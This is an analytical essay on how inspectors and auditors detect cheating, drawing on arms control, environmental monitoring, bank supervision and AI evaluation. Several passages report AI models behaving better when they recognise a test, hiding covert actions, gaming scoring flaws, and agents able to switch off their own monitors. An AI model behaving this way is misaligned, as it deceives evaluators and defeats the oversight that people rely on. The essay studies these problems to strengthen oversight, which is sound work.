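Iraq had also lied. Its first nuclear declaration was a few paragraphs long and described only what the IAEA already knew, and inspectors soon found much more. *Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) describes the trap this created. Sanctions would stay if Iraq kept denying that it had more to reveal, but if it told the truth, each disclosure would confirm that it had lied before, and the sanctions would probably still stay. The truth also included chemical and biological tests on prisoners, which were incriminating in themselves.

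The leadership could not always make its own staff cooperate either. Saddam ordered full cooperation in August 1995, but officials kept acting as if they had something to hide. Using captured Iraqi records and scientists' private papers, Braut-Hegghammer found that ministers spent hours pleading with staff to believe the orders were genuine. Some people hid documents such as centrifuge designs, in a few cases in their own gardens, because they hoped to sell them or expected the regime to fall. An inspector who dug one up would have had good reason to suspect the government of hiding it.

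UN News' *Iraq cooperating but needs to do more on 'substance'* (2003) reports that Hans Blix, the chief UN inspector, told the Security Council in January 2003 that Iraq was now letting his teams into every site they wanted to see, and with one exception had done so promptly. But earlier inspectors had listed quantities of anthrax and the nerve agent VX that Iraq had never accounted for. Blix could not be sure that such weapons were gone, the broadcaster RFE/RL (2003) reported.

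According to Britain's Iraq Inquiry, Blix said in February that his teams had found no banned weapons and that the missing items might not exist. He still expected Iraq to produce the evidence. In a statement held by the National Security Archive, he accepted that producing evidence might not always be easy, but said that "it is not the task of the inspectors to find it".

This rule is reasonable for a party that can supply the evidence, because it makes hiding things less rewarding. But better access raises coverage only if there is evidence to find. If Iraq had destroyed the anthrax with no outside witness and no adequate record, it could not have supplied the evidence however much it cooperated.

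The nuclear inspectors did better. Kelley says they were able to document that Iraq no longer had a nuclear programme, probably in part because such programmes need large plants and foreign equipment, which leave traces in many places. Early in 2003 inspectors searched the files of Baghdad trading companies and found that some aluminium tubes, which American officials thought were for enriching uranium, matched the casing of an Italian rocket. Some suspicious magnets turned out to be for loudspeakers. After the invasion, a large American search team confirmed almost all the nuclear inspectors' findings.

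The inspectors had also made mistakes that hurt Iraq's case. Contamination at the IAEA spoiled several environmental samples, and people used the results to accuse Iraq of things it had not done. In the early years, inspectors blew up buildings and equipment before studying them properly. When they later asked about one such building, the Iraqis replied that the inspectors must have known what it was, since they had blown it up.

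### When compliant parties fail

Iraq had broken its duty to declare everything, but its most important claim, that it no longer had the weapons, was true. The chance that a compliant party gets a clean report, *a* in the formula from the first section, was very low for a state in Iraq's position.

Suppose that inspectors catch and report 77% of violators, as in the earlier example of a strong inspection, but clear only 30% of compliant parties because the rest lack records. Out of 100 parties, half of them compliant, 35 compliant parties and about 38 violators would fail. The audience's estimated probability that a party complies would move only slightly, from 0.5 to about 0.48 after a failed inspection or 0.57 after a clean one. An audience that began at 0.2 would end at about 0.19 after a failure. On these invented figures, unanswered questions about old stocks would hardly be evidence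 that a country still had weapons, because a country with poor records would leave them open either way.

South Africa is a useful comparison because it too had destroyed its bombs before any inspector arrived but, unlike Iraq, it had kept the uranium. Inspectors could weigh the uranium and compare it with 15 years of records. They couldn't weigh Iraq's anthrax because it no longer existed. But other governments also trusted South Africa more. It had invited the inspectors, while Iraq had lost a war and been deceptive for years. Kelley adds that by 2003 Washington was determined to fight and pressed inspectors to say publicly that some issues remained unsettled. Two cases that differ in so many ways can't show how much the records contributed to the different outcomes.

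A careful AI developer could end up in Iraq's position without lying. If it tests a model thoroughly but deletes the logs, or makes the release decision in an unrecorded conversation, an auditor may not be able to tell it from a careless developer.

### The test behind the score

Suppose an evaluator gives the same model the same puzzles twice, and it solves 60% of them the first time and 95% the second. Between the two runs, the evaluator changed the harness, the software that connects the model to the test. The first harness works the same way for every company's models, while the second has extra features that help this model keep track of its work.

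Both scores are accurate, but the lower one is better for comparing the model with other companies' models, because the evaluator can test them all with the same harness. The higher one is better evidence of what the model can do with good support, which matters more to someone worried about dangerous abilities. A developer could quote 95% to investors and 60% to a regulator without saying anything false. An observer who knows about both harnesses can ask for the score that fits the claim.

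How the evaluator counts the results can matter just as much. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In June 2026, METR gave three different time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and warned that its figures were not robust.

One set of attempts can produce several horizons, depending on what the evaluator counts as a success. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at eight-hour tasks. It completes 40 legitimately, fails 40, and gets the other 20 marked correct by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. If those 20 count as successes, the model succeeds 60% of the time and its horizon is longer than eight hours. If they count as failures, the rate is 40% and the horizon is shorter. If the evaluator leaves them out, the rate is 50% and the horizon is eight hours.

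People can reasonably disagree about which of the three horizons is right. Finding and using the flaw may show skill, but not the skill the task was meant to measure. Someone who saw only one horizon would not know there was anything to disagree about. To judge the number, an observer needs to see the attempts and the scoring rules, and to know what tools and computing power the model had.

### Four levels of assurance

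Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels (AALs), a scale of how much readers can rely on an audit. At each higher level, auditors see more and take less on trust. The dates below are estimates from January 2026, and all but the first depend on new investment.

| Level | What the auditors see | What they still assume | A claim they might support | When it might be ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|
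| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks or months of testing several versions of one system, with safety filters on and off; a few internal documents | The company's statements are mostly true | Three weeks of tests found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Already in use |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months with partial access to the workings of key systems; samples of logs; decision records; staff in several departments | The samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving them | The company's test results hold up, and it followed its release checks for this model | Early to mid-2026 |
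| AAL-3, high | Years of full access to all models, training data, computing records and safety discussions | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The company has carried out no secret training run above an agreed size | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Constant monitoring with logs that reveal tampering; tests of the hardware; unannounced visits by several independent teams | Nobody has found a completely new way to cheat or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography | The company has kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to evade them | Possibly late 2027 |

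The claim at AAL-1, much like the IAEA's in 1992, is about what auditors did not find where they looked. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors at this level could miss dangerous abilities that take skill to bring out and anything the company deliberately hid. Auditors at AAL-2 could still miss a determined fraud, but they repeat a sample of the company's own tests, so they have a good chance of noticing if it published only the flattering results. They also check that the model they test is the one customers use.

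At AAL-3, auditors try to show that something is absent, much as the inspectors did in South Africa. Large training runs need a lot of computing power, so the auditors compare the work the company's chips could have done with the work it has declared. Suppose a company runs 100,000 chips for 90 days, or 9 million chip-days, and can account for 8.1 million of them. If a worrying training run would take 500,000 chip-days, the unexplained 900,000 would be enough for one. To rule that out, the company would have to explain all but about 5% of its computing. A larger gap could mean a hidden training run, or just poor records of idle chips and failed experiments.

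Brundage and colleagues think that when a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors should draw adverse conclusions, as financial auditors do. This makes more sense for refusals than for gaps in the records, because a company can reverse a refusal but may be unable to fill a gap. Telling companies in advance which records to keep would make it fairer to hold gaps against them too.

AAL-4 is meant to convince even an audience that expects the company to cheat at every opportunity. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the United States and China might need it to check each other's compliance with an agreement on AI safety.

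They say that neither of the top two levels is feasible yet, for technical and organisational reasons. Accounting for computing power is difficult, and full assurance would also require cryptographic proof of how a company trained its models and ways to detect tampering with its chips. Inspection also exposes secrets, and the tools for protecting them are immature. One system for testing a model while protecting both sides' secrets has been trialled with Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute, but only on small models not in commercial use. AAL-3 would also require someone other than the audited company to pay the auditors.

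Brundage and colleagues guess that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000–$600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. These sums are small for the largest developers, so money is probably not the main obstacle. The paper does not measure how often auditors at each level would catch a violation. Its descriptions of what each level can detect are informed judgements and do not include values for c or d.

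### Models that recognise a test

Evaluators often have only "black-box" access: they can give a model instructions and read its answers but can't look at its workings. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) that such access is becoming inadequate for detecting deception, because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may behave better as a result.

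In an experiment with OpenAI's o3 model, researchers edited the reasoning that the model writes before it acts. When they removed passages in which the model recognised that it was being tested, the rate of covert actions (things that the model did and tried to hide) rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%.

These differences could change the result of a short test. If trials were independent, an evaluator who ran ten of them would see no covert action about 24% of the time at the 13.2% rate, but about 6% at the 24.2% rate. Editing a model's reasoning might affect its behaviour in other ways, so the figures don't isolate the effect perfectly. But the rate moved in the expected direction both when the researchers removed the passages and when they added them, which makes a side effect a less likely explanation.

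Reading a model's written reasoning won't reveal every case in which it recognises a test, because it can do so without writing that it has. Anthropic found signs of this in the internal activity of its Mythos Preview model at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for recognition the model put into words. The higher figure depends on Anthropic's interpretation of that activity, and nobody has an independent record of whether the model had recognised a test to check it against.

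Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have several kinds of access:

- **Raw reasoning:** the full text that a model writes before it answers, which may show that it recognised a test or planned to deceive.
- **Fine-tuning:** permission to train the model further.
- **Versions with weaker safeguards:** these may reveal tendencies that safety training has hidden but not removed.
- **Activations:** the numbers inside the model as it works, which may contain signs of deception that its answers do not.
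- **Steering:** a way to suppress the internal patterns linked to recognising a test, so that the model behaves more as it would in ordinary use.

Apollo argues that when a company's own staff use one of these methods, outside evaluators should get equivalent access unless the company can show that they don't need it. This access would help evaluators repeat the company's work, which is also one aim of an AAL-2 audit. It goes well beyond AAL-1, where auditors may read the model's reasoning and switch off some filters but do not see its activations. If Apollo is right, an AAL-1 audit can provide little assurance that a model would not deceive its users.

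Apollo's business is testing models, so it would benefit from wider access. It wrote the piece with AVERI, where Brundage works, and some Apollo staff contributed to *Frontier AI Auditing*, so the two works do not independently support each other. The o3 experiment is stronger evidence than their agreement because it shows that evaluators with only black-box access could have missed an effect large enough to change their conclusion.

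## How the observed party hides or stages the evidence

People also behave differently when they know someone is watching, and an organisation has more ways to change its behaviour than a model in a test. Its managers can choose where to hold a discussion, when to run a check and what to write down.

A careless company that expects an inspector might move the conduct out of view. It could run its riskiest experiments at a subsidiary, or settle release decisions over the phone. This relocation lowers the observer's coverage. The company might instead perform, behaving well for as long as the inspection lasts, so that even a perfect observer would find nothing wrong.

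The observed party might also keep a proper safety procedure, with a committee and signed forms, while its managers make the real decisions elsewhere. Meyer and Rowan's *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) is the classic account of this gap, which they called decoupling. Organisations adopt the structures that outsiders expect because doing so brings legitimacy and resources. If those structures get in the way of the work, the organisation can keep them for show and do the work separately.

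Decoupling doesn't require anyone to lie. A committee can meet, keep accurate minutes, and believe that it is in charge. An observer who checks only whether the procedure exists will find good evidence that it does, but its existence hardly matters. It is more useful to ask whether the committee has ever delayed or changed a release. Even that test is imperfect, since a careful company may bring its committee nothing worth delaying.

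### When watching makes people less candid

Observation can make evidence less reliable even when nobody has anything to hide. In *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, Prat (2005) models an expert who wants to seem able and an employer trying to judge the expert's ability. The employer sees either only the consequence of the expert's decision or both the decision and its consequence.

In this version of Prat's numerical example, the expert is a product reviewer. Half of all products are faulty. A good reviewer recognises every faulty product but can only guess about sound ones, while a poor reviewer guesses about everything. Half of all reviewers are good, and neither the reviewer nor the employer knows whether the reviewer is good or poor. Reviewers care only about their reputations.

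If the employer learns whether each decision was right but not what the decision was, reviewers do best by following their own judgement. Out of 80 products, they then reject 30 of the 40 faulty ones and approve 20 of the 40 sound ones, so they are right 50 times. A right decision raises the employer's belief that the reviewer is good from 50% to 60%.

Now suppose the employer sees the decision too. Rejecting a faulty product raises the employer's belief that the reviewer is good to 67%, and approving one lowers it to zero, because good reviewers never make that mistake. If the product turns out to be sound, the belief stays at 50% either way. Rejecting can only help a reviewer's reputation, so even a reviewer who thinks a product is sound will want to reject it. In equilibrium, reviewers therefore make the same decision every time, whatever they think of the product. They are right only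 half the time, and the employer learns nothing about who is good.

Watching decisions does this damage only when one decision is much better evidence of ability than the other. Let F be the share of faulty products that a reviewer suspects and S the share of sound products that a reviewer wrongly suspects. When half of all products are faulty and suspicion is the better sign of ability, reviewers can keep following their judgement under observation if:

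(S for poor reviewers − S for good ones) / (F for good reviewers − F for poor ones) ≥ average S / average F

In the example, the left side of the condition is zero, because good reviewers are no better than poor ones at judging sound products, and the right side is two-thirds. If good reviewers wrongly suspected only a quarter of sound products, both sides would equal a half and the condition would just hold. The employer would then gain from watching, because reviewers would still decide honestly and their decisions would help show which of them were good.

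In Prat's model, observing the consequences of experts' decisions doesn't make the experts conform. It also makes observing the decisions themselves safer, because an expert who goes against their own judgement to look clever is more likely to be visibly wrong. Prat therefore expects the two kinds of openness to go together, and suggests keeping decisions private until their consequences appear. Freedom-of-information laws follow a similar pattern. When Prat was writing, more than 30 countries had such laws, and all the laws allowed some secrecy while officials were still deciding.

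This is an objection to watching people whose candid judgement the observer needs, such as staff arguing about whether a test result is worrying. It is strongest when nobody will find out soon who was right, which is common in AI safety because a model that should never have passed review may do no visible harm for years. It is much weaker against checking whether a company ran a test or kept its logs, because those checks are meant to make people conform.

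Prat's model also leaves out the usual reason for an inspection, which is that the inspected party may benefit from a bad decision. His expert gains from one only through reputation, whereas a company may profit from releasing a dangerous product early, and privacy would help it do so. A regulator could compromise by letting a safety team argue in private and reading the minutes later, but a team that expects this may tailor the minutes to the regulator too.

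### Pollution on the days nobody measures

Staged behavior is normally hard to measure, because measuring it requires a record of what the party does when the official observer is away. Satellites provide such a record for American air pollution. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) judges whether counties meet its limits on fine particles partly from monitors that run only one day in six, on dates it publishes a year ahead. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) uses satellite readings to compare the air on monitored and unmonitored days at 1,193 of these monitoring sites between 2001 and 2013.

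The satellite detected 1.6% less pollution on monitored days, about the same as the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. When a county had the most to lose, because the previous month's pollution had been above the annual limit, the gap exceeded 7%. It disappeared when the air had recently been clean. A county averaging 15.5 micrograms per cubic metre on unmonitored days would record about 14.4 if its monitored days were 7% cleaner, below the limit of 15.

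It is hard to think of an innocent reason for pollution to fall every sixth day, and Zou's other comparisons make one even less likely. Pollution did not fall on those days around monitors that ran daily, or around sites that followed the same calendar but measured pollutants without a legal limit. When the EPA retired a monitor, the gap between monitored and unmonitored days closed there, mainly because pollution rose on the days that had been monitored. Polluters seem to have cut back while the monitor was running without making up for it later. The percentages are less certain than the pattern, because the satellite passes over only once a day, at about 10:30 a.m., and measures the whole column of air instead of the air at ground level.

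Factories may not have managed this alone. Penalties fall on the county, and few factories would know how close it was to the limit. Local governments do know, and they can issue public warnings to ask people to drive less and save energy. Zou found that they were 10% more likely to issue one on a monitored day. The increase accounts for only about 100 of 6,232 warnings, but it shows officials helping to stage the evidence the EPA would use to judge them.

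Randomizing the monitoring dates may not prevent gaming, because staff have to collect the filters and laboratories have to analyse them, so somebody must know the dates in advance and might pass them on. More frequent monitoring may be easier. At sites that ran every third day, the gap was under 0.3% and could have been due to chance, although Zou found signs of gaming at some of them. In 1993 the EPA estimated that a site cost about $21,000 a year with measurements every sixth day and about $41,000 with daily measurements.

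Whoever runs a monitor can also switch it off, as OpenAI's internal agents could with theirs. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou looked for air-quality monitors that tended not to be running when local governments had forecast bad air. One in Jersey City took 33% fewer samples on days with a pollution alert, and 14 metropolitan areas had clusters of monitors with similar patterns. An observer who treated the missing days as ordinary gaps would have thought the air was cleaner than it was.

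### Surprise inspections of Italian banks

Banks have a reason to hide bad loans, because admitting a loss reduces the capital they hold to meet regulators' requirements. Some keep lending to a failing firm so that its old loan still looks healthy. In *The Real Effects of Bank Supervision*, Passalacqua, Angelini and colleagues (2020) studied the effects of unannounced Bank of Italy inspections on small mutual banks.

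Each year between 2010 and 2017, the central bank screened out the healthier mutual banks, which left about 143 eligible for inspection. It then inspected an average of about 77 of them, and an unpublished computer ranking and a shortage of inspectors determined which ones. The inspected banks were similar to the eligible banks that were not inspected, apart from a difference in profits that the researchers controlled for. A typical team had five inspectors, three of them from Rome so that they would not be too close to the local bank. Teams stayed for 66 days on average and could read loan applications, internal papers and emails between the bank and its borrowers.

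After an inspection, a bank's reported bad loans rose by 3.6% compared with those of eligible banks that were not inspected, or by 3.1% according to another figure in the paper. The rise came in the first quarter after the inspection began. The two groups showed no sign of a difference beforehand, so the banks do not seem to have expected the inspection. The banks had been reporting loans that were already bad as sound, and the inspectors made them reclassify those loans.

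Some of these changes may reflect stricter judgement by the inspectors rather than dishonesty by the bank, since whether a struggling borrower will repay is partly a matter of opinion. The result also applies only to the weaker banks that remained after the first screening. Because every inspection was a surprise, the study can't separate the effect of surprise from the effect of two months of reading files. Passalacqua and colleagues do cite research on stress tests, whose dates banks know in advance. Banks moved into safer investments before those tests and returned to their old ones afterwards.

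The inspections seem to have changed what the banks did as well as what they reported. Lending fell temporarily by a little over 2%, and the entire drop was in loans to failing firms. Directors became more likely to leave the board, and the banks hired more staff for internal control. These changes were burdensome for the banks and lasted after the inspectors had left, so they are less likely than a new loan label to have been staged.

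Supervisors can also check a bank's reports against other data without visiting the bank. *The Disciplining Effect of Bank Supervision* (Degryse, Huylebroek and Van Doornik) found that when Brazil's central bank acted on problems flagged by its supervisory software, banks revealed inconsistencies in their reported credit risk.

### Soviet and American biological sites in 1991

The Soviet Union hid a biological weapons programme inside what looked like civilian medicine. A 1972 treaty had banned such weapons but provided for no routine inspections. Alibek, the former first deputy chief of the state pharmaceutical agency Biopreparat, writes in his memoir *Biohazard* that the agency's main job was to develop and produce weapons from viruses, toxins and bacteria. It was the centre of a secret network of more than forty sites in Russia and Kazakhstan.

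Soviet leaders also disagreed about how much to admit. Papers published by the National Security Archive show that the leaders decided to keep blaming natural causes for an anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk, although one memo contains a hint of a link to the military compound there. When the Foreign Ministry proposed a little more openness in January 1990, the defence minister objected strongly.

By then Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of Biopreparat's Leningrad institute, had defected to Britain and described the programme. Under pressure from London and Washington, Moscow let American and British experts visit four Biopreparat institutes in January 1991. One was at Obolensk, south of Moscow, where the official task was to prevent, diagnose and treat diseases such as anthrax. Newsweek's *Planning a Plague* reports that the visitors found a chamber for testing germs in the air and a reinforced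 one for tests with explosives. A laboratory developing treatments might have a use for the first, but it would have no obvious need for the second. The visit confirmed the experts' existing belief that the Soviet Union was deeply involved in research on offensive weapons.

The Soviet side did not concede this. The Spectator (1993) reports that until the attempted coup of August 1991, Mikhail Gorbachev answered Western requests by saying he would look into the matter.

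A Soviet team made the return visit in December 1991, to three current or former military sites and a vaccine laboratory in the United States. Its members had grown up assuming that the Americans were cheating too. Alibek, who was on the team, later said that what he saw persuaded him that the United States had no offensive programme. By his account, military officials still wanted the team's report to say it had found evidence of one. He had seen the same buildings as his colleagues, so wider access would not have settled that disagreement.

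Wider access would have helped the Western visitors more. Zilinskas, a specialist in biological weapons, lists the main Soviet offensive facilities of the 1980s. The list includes all four institutes on the January tour, as well as three Ministry of Defence institutes and a test site on an island in the Aral Sea, none of which the visitors saw. Even after a new agreement in 1992, British and American experts had visited only five sites by April 1994, all non-military, a minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1994).

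Surprise might have added less, because even with time to clean laboratories and rehearse their answers, the hosts couldn't easily remove a reinforced chamber. Cross-checking was the most valuable of the three, since the visitors knew from Pasechnik's account where to look and had a reason to doubt the official explanation.

Russia admitted to the offensive programme only after a change of government, in a decree President Yeltsin issued in April 1992. In September his government said it had violated the treaty until that March and agreed to open its laboratories in return for access to American ones, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Russia Admits It Violated Pact on Biological Warfare* (1992). Even then, The Spectator thought there was evidence that the deceit was continuing.

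### Boeing, the FAA and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, had far more access to Boeing than any foreign inspector had to Biopreparat. It could ask for designs and test results, and some of Boeing's own employees carried out certification work on its behalf. It still failed to understand MCAS, a flight-control system on the 737 MAX that could push the aircraft's nose down because of one faulty sensor. This happened in two crashes, in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019, which killed 346 people in total.

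According to a September 2020 report by the majority staff of the House transportation committee, Boeing employees in 2013 discussed describing MCAS to outsiders as part of an existing function, because calling it new might mean more certification work and pilot training. The report also describes a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the FAA about this.

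Boeing originally designed MCAS to work only at high speed but extended it to low speeds in 2016. In a January 2021 deferred prosecution agreement, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training about this change. As a result, the group left MCAS out of its report, and U.S. airlines' manuals and training materials omitted it too. A jury acquitted one of the pilots of fraud in 2022, so Boeing's admission does not settle what each pilot knew or intended.

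According to the same agreement, other Boeing employees had told the FAA staff who decided whether the aircraft was airworthy that MCAS now worked at low speeds. The FAA therefore already had the information that its training group lacked. Comparing what Boeing had told the two groups would have exposed the contradiction, while wider access or a surprise visit would not have fixed the problem. The FAA could also have asked its own pilots to fly the sensor failure in a simulator to test its effects directly instead of relying on Boeing's description.

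### What OpenAI's board knew

A company's board can see more of the company than almost any outsider, but it usually depends on the chief executive for information. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. He returned within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

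Helen Toner, one of those directors, said in a May 2024 podcast that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes. As a result, she said, the board could hardly tell how well those processes were working or what might need to change.

*The Optimist* (2025), Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, reports that he told the board that a joint safety panel with Microsoft had approved three new features of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Toner asked for the paperwork and found that the panel had approved only one. If this is right, the review procedure existed and its records were accurate, but what Altman told the board didn't match them.

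OpenAI's new board commissioned a review from the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. WilmerHale concluded that the old board had dismissed Altman because their relationship had broken down and it no longer trusted him, not because of concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. It found that the board had the authority to dismiss him but that his conduct did not require it. It also criticised the board for acting hastily, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond.

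These findings contradict Toner less than they may seem to. A director can lose trust in a chief executive over inaccurate statements about safety processes without believing that any particular product is dangerous. The published summary includes an explanation of why the board acted, but no finding on whether Altman's statements about those processes were accurate. OpenAI did not publish the full report, so outsiders can't check whether WilmerHale examined the question.

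The board could already ask for almost any record, so a right to wider access would have added little. Routine cross-checking would have added more. The safety panel could have sent its decisions straight to the directors, and regular private meetings with safety staff would have given the board a second account to compare with Altman's. Surprise inspections could have helped only a little, because the directors' problem was not that OpenAI staged things before they arrived. According to Hagey, Toner exposed the discrepancy with one request for documents, but she had to think of making it.

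## Whether the observer reports what it saw

OpenAI's new board chose the law firm that reviewed Altman's dismissal, and OpenAI decided how much of the firm's work to publish. Anyone who relies on an auditor has to judge the auditor's honesty as well as the company's.

In the formula for a clean report, this is the reporting step, r, and weakness there does as much damage as poor coverage.

### Who hires the auditor

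The company under audit usually chooses the auditor, pays it, gives it access and can dismiss it, so the auditor depends on that company. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that in every audit market they knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly.

An auditor's incentives are similar to those of a company tempted to make a false claim. An auditor that cares only about money will report a violation if its expected loss from being caught hiding it is greater than the business it would lose by reporting it.

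Suppose an auditor makes $100,000 a year in profit from a client and hopes to keep the client for five more years, so $500,000 is at stake. Exposure might cost the auditor $5 million, but at a 5% chance the expected loss is $250,000, so the auditor does better by pleasing the client. The chance of exposure would have to exceed 10% to change that. A reputation for strictness may also drive away other clients.

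This can matter even when auditors aren't corrupt. Duflo and colleagues cite research by Bazerman and others suggesting that people who are deeply involved in a client's interests can't stay impartial even if they try. They also cite Strobl and Xia's comparison of ratings from two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the first agency seemed to have more business at stake.

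Even an AI evaluator that takes no fee can depend on the developer, because it needs the developer's permission to see anything that isn't public. Brundage and colleagues write that developers usually grant this access through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can strongly influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. An evaluator that publishes a harsh report may not get access to the developer's next model.

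### The Gujarat experiment

Researchers can rarely measure how often auditors lie, because they would need to know the truth independently. Duflo and colleagues measured this in Gujarat, India, where plants with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly environmental audit since 1996. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit in three seasons, measure air and water pollution, and report to the plant and the regulator.

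The safeguards required auditors to get a new certificate every two years, allowed certificates to be revoked for inaccurate reports, and barred firms from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row. But plants reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit, when a proper one cost about 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study. Presumably some auditors were skipping some measurements.

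The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat during the 2009 and 2010 audits. The researchers picked 233 of them at random for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that these "back-checks" could happen.
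- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other 240 plants kept hiring their own auditors. Late in the second year, the colleges also made surprise checks at some of these plants, so the researchers could compare auditors' honesty under the two systems.

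Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for suspended particles in the air, but the back-checks found 59% of plants over the limit. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-checks. If the plants had been aiming to stay just under the limit, the back-checks would have clustered there too.

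Across all the pollutants, 56% of back-check readings were within the limits, but auditors reported a figure 29 percentage points higher. If auditors never reported a compliant reading as a violation, they reported about 65% of violations as compliant. That puts c·d·r at around 0.35 and means that only two in three reports of compliance were correct. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. On the same assumption, c·d·r rose to about 0.86, and about 92% of reports of compliance were correct.

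Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they too reported far more violations at plants under the new system. The improvement therefore did not come only from attracting more honest auditors. Part of it may have come from better detection, since an auditor who takes no measurements can't find a violation to report or conceal.

Six months after the last audits, the researchers took their own pollution readings at the plants. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, and most of the fall was in water pollution. The differences in air pollution and in how many readings met the legal limits were small enough to be due to chance. The number meeting the limits apparently changed little because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts and often remained over the limits afterwards. These plants had the most to fear from an honest report, because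 the regulator threatened closure or ordered a plant's utilities cut off in over 70% of cases when a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% when it was less than one and a half times the limit.

The size of the fall is less certain than the change in reporting. The estimated fall depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and it shrinks to about 0.11 if the researchers cap the highest 1% of readings.

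Duflo and colleagues introduced the new system as a package, so they can't say how much each part contributed. They also doubt that some of the parts would work alone. If a central fund paid auditors but plants still chose them, auditors would still compete to be lenient. If auditors had good pay and random assignments but nobody checked their work, they could collect the fee without doing the work or take a bribe. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which is the best clue about the effect of a single part. But every plant in the new system got the bonuses at once, so something else that changed at the same time could have caused the jump.

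According to 3ie, a non-profit that supported the study, Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment and double-checking in January 2015. The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that auditors and the people who double-check their work might learn to collude over a longer period.

### Few auditors and no agreed measure

Gujarat had at least 34 audit firms to choose from in each year of the experiment, and more firms wanted to join than it needed. Far fewer organisations can test a frontier AI model. If a regulator drew at random from three evaluators, a developer could try to stay on good terms with all of them. The evaluators would also have few possible clients, so losing one would take away a larger share of their income. An auditor with five equal clients loses 20% of its income when one leaves, compared with 1% for an auditor with 100.

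One advantage of a small market may be that a well-known auditor has more reputation to protect. Duflo and colleagues accept this but point out that even very concentrated audit markets in the United States have not kept reports reliable without a regulator's oversight. They also suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as an AI evaluator probably would.

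AI evaluation has no agreed measure, which is a harder problem. Gujarat's auditors and back-checkers measured the same pollutants with the same equipment and procedures, so a large, consistent difference between their readings was good evidence of dishonesty. Two honest AI evaluators can get very different scores for the same model if they use different harnesses. Paying them a bonus for agreement could reward them for copying each other's methods, including the mistakes.

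Back-checks should work better for claims about safety practice. If one auditor reports that a company finished its tests before releasing a model, another can check the dates in the same logs. Back-checks could also work for capability claims if both evaluators tested the same version of the model with the same tools and scoring rules.

Even an honest audit may not change a company's conduct. Gujarat's dirtiest plants cut their pollution when the regulator could see their true readings and was willing to shut them down. An AI developer faces much less pressure to change if its auditor reports only to the developer's board.

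### Examiners inside the banks

Public employees avoid one of the auditor's conflicts of interest because the company they watch doesn't pay them. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervises some of the largest American banks, stations examiners inside them. The Federal Reserve Board's *New York Operations Review Scope Memorandum* (2008) describes the benefit as direct access to information and staff on site. It also mentions specialists who sat with these teams but reported to a separate risk unit.

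The examiners still failed to prevent the 2008 financial crisis. The following year, the New York Fed's president asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reports that Beim could ask anyone anything, on condition that his findings stayed secret. He said the secrecy freed his team to be frank, which is consistent with Prat's argument for private deliberation. A commission investigating the crisis published Beim's report in 2011.

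Beim found that Fed officials had noticed risks building and given long presentations about them, but the meetings ended without anyone proposing what to do. The weak step was therefore reporting rather than detection. One supervisor told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Senior officials asked Beim to remove the quotation, and he refused.

He traced the problem partly to the examiners' relations with the banks. Bloomberg News' *Plan to Stop Banks From Seducing Regulators Dies Under Trump* quotes his finding that examiners relied on good relationships to do their jobs and often thought a "non-confrontational style" would help. Examiners also feared contradicting their superiors, and managers weakened findings until everybody could agree on them. According to CU Times' *Fed to Blame for 2008 Financial Crisis* (2014), examiners were also demoralised when a bank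 complained about them and senior managers gave them too little support.

These findings come mostly from interviews with staff after a disaster, when people may remember their own doubts as clearer than they were. Beim also had no comparison group of examiners who worked from outside, so he couldn't show how much of the deference came from working inside the banks.

### The Segarra recordings

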